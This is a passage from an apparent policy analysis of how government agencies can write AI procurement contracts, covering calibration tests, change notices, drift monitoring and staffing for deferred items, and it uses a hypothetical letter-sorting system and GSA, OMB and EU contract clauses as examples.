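A has the lower error rate and B has the better worst-case count, so each is more accurate by one measure. The last two rows are more useful for the decision. Choosing A prevents 144 errors a week but takes 53 more hours of staff time, or about 22 minutes per error prevented. If the agency usually spends more than 22 minutes putting a lost letter right, A is the better choice.

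Payment terms can undermine this requirement. A supplier paid for each letter its system sorts earns more by lowering the confidence threshold, even if many of the extra letters go to the wrong place. The contract would need a deduction for errors to remove that incentive.

For systems that write free text, the contract also has to define abstention. Raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and a buyer and a supplier could easily confuse the two as well. Abstention could also be mistaken for a prohibited refusal. GSA's March draft barred systems from refusing to produce output because of a supplier's discretionary policies, so a buyer that copies this wording should state that the ban doesn't cover abstaining because of uncertainty.

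A buyer can make the duty to acknowledge uncertainty enforceable by turning it into a test. The agency could take 100 letters that each clearly belong to one department and remove the detail that identifies the department, such as the name of the benefit claimed. The system should defer most of the altered letters and few of the originals. This test is a small version of the comparison between ambiguous and straightforward questions in OMB's second memo.

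### Calibration on the buyer's own letters

This requirement applies if the system produces a confidence score and someone relies on it. Suppose the letter system defers every letter that scores below 80%. Most sorted letters will have scores near 100%, so a random sample would contain very few near the threshold, where calibration matters most. The agency should sample by score, for example 200 letters from each of four bands, which takes about 53 hours.

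Suppose 100 letters a week score between 80% and 90%, and staff find that only 130 of the 200 sampled from that band went to the right department. The system is right 65% of the time when it should be right about 85% of the time. The interval around 65% runs from about 58% to 71%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If the agency raises the threshold to 90%, staff receive another 100 letters a week and prevent about 35 errors, assuming they sort those letters correctly. They spend about 11 minutes for each error they prevent, half as many as if the agency chose A over B.

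The supplier's calibration results from other customers can't replace this check, because the same score from the same model can be right much more often on one task than on another. Many suppliers will not provide token probabilities, but the agency can test any score it receives, including one the model writes in words. The test doesn't work for an assistant that drafts policy advice on questions where experts disagree about the right answer, because nobody can calculate how often an 80% score is right. The buyer should not pay for such a score or let staff rely on it.

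### Notice of changes and a repeat test

A supplier of general-purpose AI doesn't need a regulator's permission to change its model, so the buyer has to use the contract to secure the delay that medical rules provide. GSA's seven-day notice is a weak substitute. If an update raised the error rate from 1% to 3%, the agency could misdirect 176 extra letters in the week before the supplier notified it. The supplier also has to recognise that performance has fallen, which is difficult if it has never seen the letters.

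The March draft offered better protection by requiring the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days with a major version and 15 days with a minor one. The agency could then run its 1,000 test letters through both versions. It already has the right answers, so staff would need to check only the letters whose outcome changed. If 3% changed, the review would take two hours.

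Suppliers object that "material change" is hard to define, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) was among those that criticised the June draft's wording. The parties could use the repeat test to define the term, agreeing that an update is material if it changes more than, say, 2% of outcomes on the test letters. They would first run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change without an update.

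In the EU clauses, the definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes the supplier planned in its first assessment. A supplier that lists routine model updates as planned changes could therefore avoid a new assessment each time. Buyers using these clauses can close this gap by requiring the repeat test after every update, planned or not.

### Drift thresholds with a stated response

Incoming mail changes even when the model stays the same, for example after a new benefit or a redesigned form. The easiest warning sign to track is the deferral rate, because staff don't have to check any letters to measure it. With 10,000 letters a week and a usual rate of 12%, chance alone would rarely move the weekly rate outside 11% to 13%.

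Errors among sorted letters are harder to see, because nobody reads those letters unless the agency samples them. Suppose the agency checks 150 a week, which takes 10 hours, and treats five or more errors in a week as an alarm. If the true error rate stays at 1%, it will get about one false alarm a year. If the rate rises to 3%, the chance of an alarm within two weeks is 72%.

The contract should then say what happens. For example, the agency could check another 500 letters within two days. If the error rate is above 2%, the supplier restores the previous version or the agency raises the threshold. If neither works, the agency suspends the system and stops paying. Such terms have support in OMB's encouragement of rollback and GSA's right to suspend use.

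Suspension is a credible threat only if the agency can manage without the system. Sorting all 10,000 letters by hand would take 667 hours a week, or about 17 full-time staff. If the agency has reassigned those staff, it will probably keep using a faulty system while it argues with the supplier. It could reduce this risk by training staff from other teams to sort letters, or by keeping a second supplier's system configured and tested.

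### People to receive the deferred letters

The 1,200 deferred letters need 80 hours of staff time a week, which is two full-time staff before allowing for leave. They may need more, since letters that are hard for the system to process may also take people longer to read. At a deferral rate of 18%, the work grows to 120 hours. The contract could therefore set a maximum deferral rate, with a price reduction if the rate exceeds it.

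The supplier can help by reporting which kinds of letter its system defers, so that the agency can send disputed tax bills to someone who understands tax. The rest is the agency's responsibility. The EU clauses require the supplier to make oversight possible, but they do not require the buyer to provide the people to do it.

The mammography experiments suggest two further precautions. Staff should decide where a deferred letter belongs before they see the system's guess, since people tend to follow wrong suggestions. The agency should also check the staff's accuracy, for example by mixing 50 letters with known answers into the pile each month. This would take a little over three hours a month and show whether the 98% accuracy assumed in the comparison of suppliers was realistic.

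### What a contract cannot copy

Unlike a regulator, a buyer cannot order a recall and does not see other customers' failures. GSA's clause requires contractors to report a material violation of it within 72 hours, but a series of misdirected letters at another agency may not count as a violation. A buyer could ask its supplier to pass on serious faults that other customers report, but the supplier would decide what counted as serious, and confidentiality terms might stop it from giving details.

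### Small buyers

A town council that receives 300 letters a week doesn't have enough of them to test many things, and it has too little money to interest a large supplier. Even GSA, with the federal government's spending behind it, softened its clause after companies in the industry commented on it. The final version limits a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a failed system to 25% of the order's value.

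Shared testing would help most with the lack of data. If 40 councils each spent 133 hours preparing their own test of 1,000 letters, the total would be more than 5,300 hours. A central purchasing body could prepare one test of 3,000 letters in 400 hours, or 10 hours per council. Each council would still need a local check, because pooled results can hide local failures, as seen with the sepsis model whose thresholds differed between hospitals. Checking 149 of its own sorted letters would take each council another 10 hours.

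A central body could also negotiate notice periods, collect fault reports from its members and hold a developer's confidential documents, much as the FDA proposes to do with its master files. The American government already has part of this. OMB told GSA to build a shared repository of AI purchasing tools and contract wording, but only the executive branch can use it, so it doesn't help the town council.

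### Vendors' objections

Suppliers had three main complaints about GSA's drafts that also apply to the requirements above. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the government to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed tests. A supplier can reasonably want to know how the buyer will judge its product, but it can also tune a system to a public test, and the answers may end up in a model's training data. The agency can publish its sorting rules, pass marks and some sample letters while keeping the test letters secret.

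Companies that build on another firm's model object that they can answer only for what they control (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). OMB partly agrees, noting that what a reseller can disclose depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. This is a strong objection to demands for the developer's training records but a weak one to a required test of the configured system, because the integrator chose the model and can run the test itself.

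The burden on small suppliers is the most serious complaint. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that a small firm may struggle to report changes if the platform it uses updates often. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased start and lighter compliance duties. A buyer can reduce this burden by running the repeat test every month, whether or not it receives notice of a change. The test then detects changes that the small firm may not know about.

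Some vendors may refuse. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, and Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw it (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA went ahead with a revised version. The clause is less than two months old, so it is too early to tell whether suppliers will sign it, raise their prices or stop selling to the government. A small buyer has less bargaining power, but with only access to the product it can still test before signing, choose a short contract and keep checking a weekly sample.

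### When compliance becomes paperwork

A supplier could meet many of these requirements with documents that nobody reads. The EU clauses, for example, leave the accuracy annex blank, so the parties could write "appropriate" in it and sign. The FDA summaries that omitted the sample size show the same weakness in medicine.

The best protection is to ask only for figures that the agency will use to make a decision. It can use the error rate to decide whether to accept the system, the deferral rate to decide how many staff it needs, and the weekly sample to decide whether to keep paying. It can't make any of these decisions from a 60-page model card, although the card may help to explain a failure. OMB's second memo advises agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a failure.

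Checking has to cost less than the errors it prevents. In the letter example, the weekly sample takes 10 hours and the deferred letters take 80, compared with 667 hours to sort everything by hand, so the agency can easily spare the time for both. With a tool that suggests titles for internal memos, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, so the same programme would not be worth the money.
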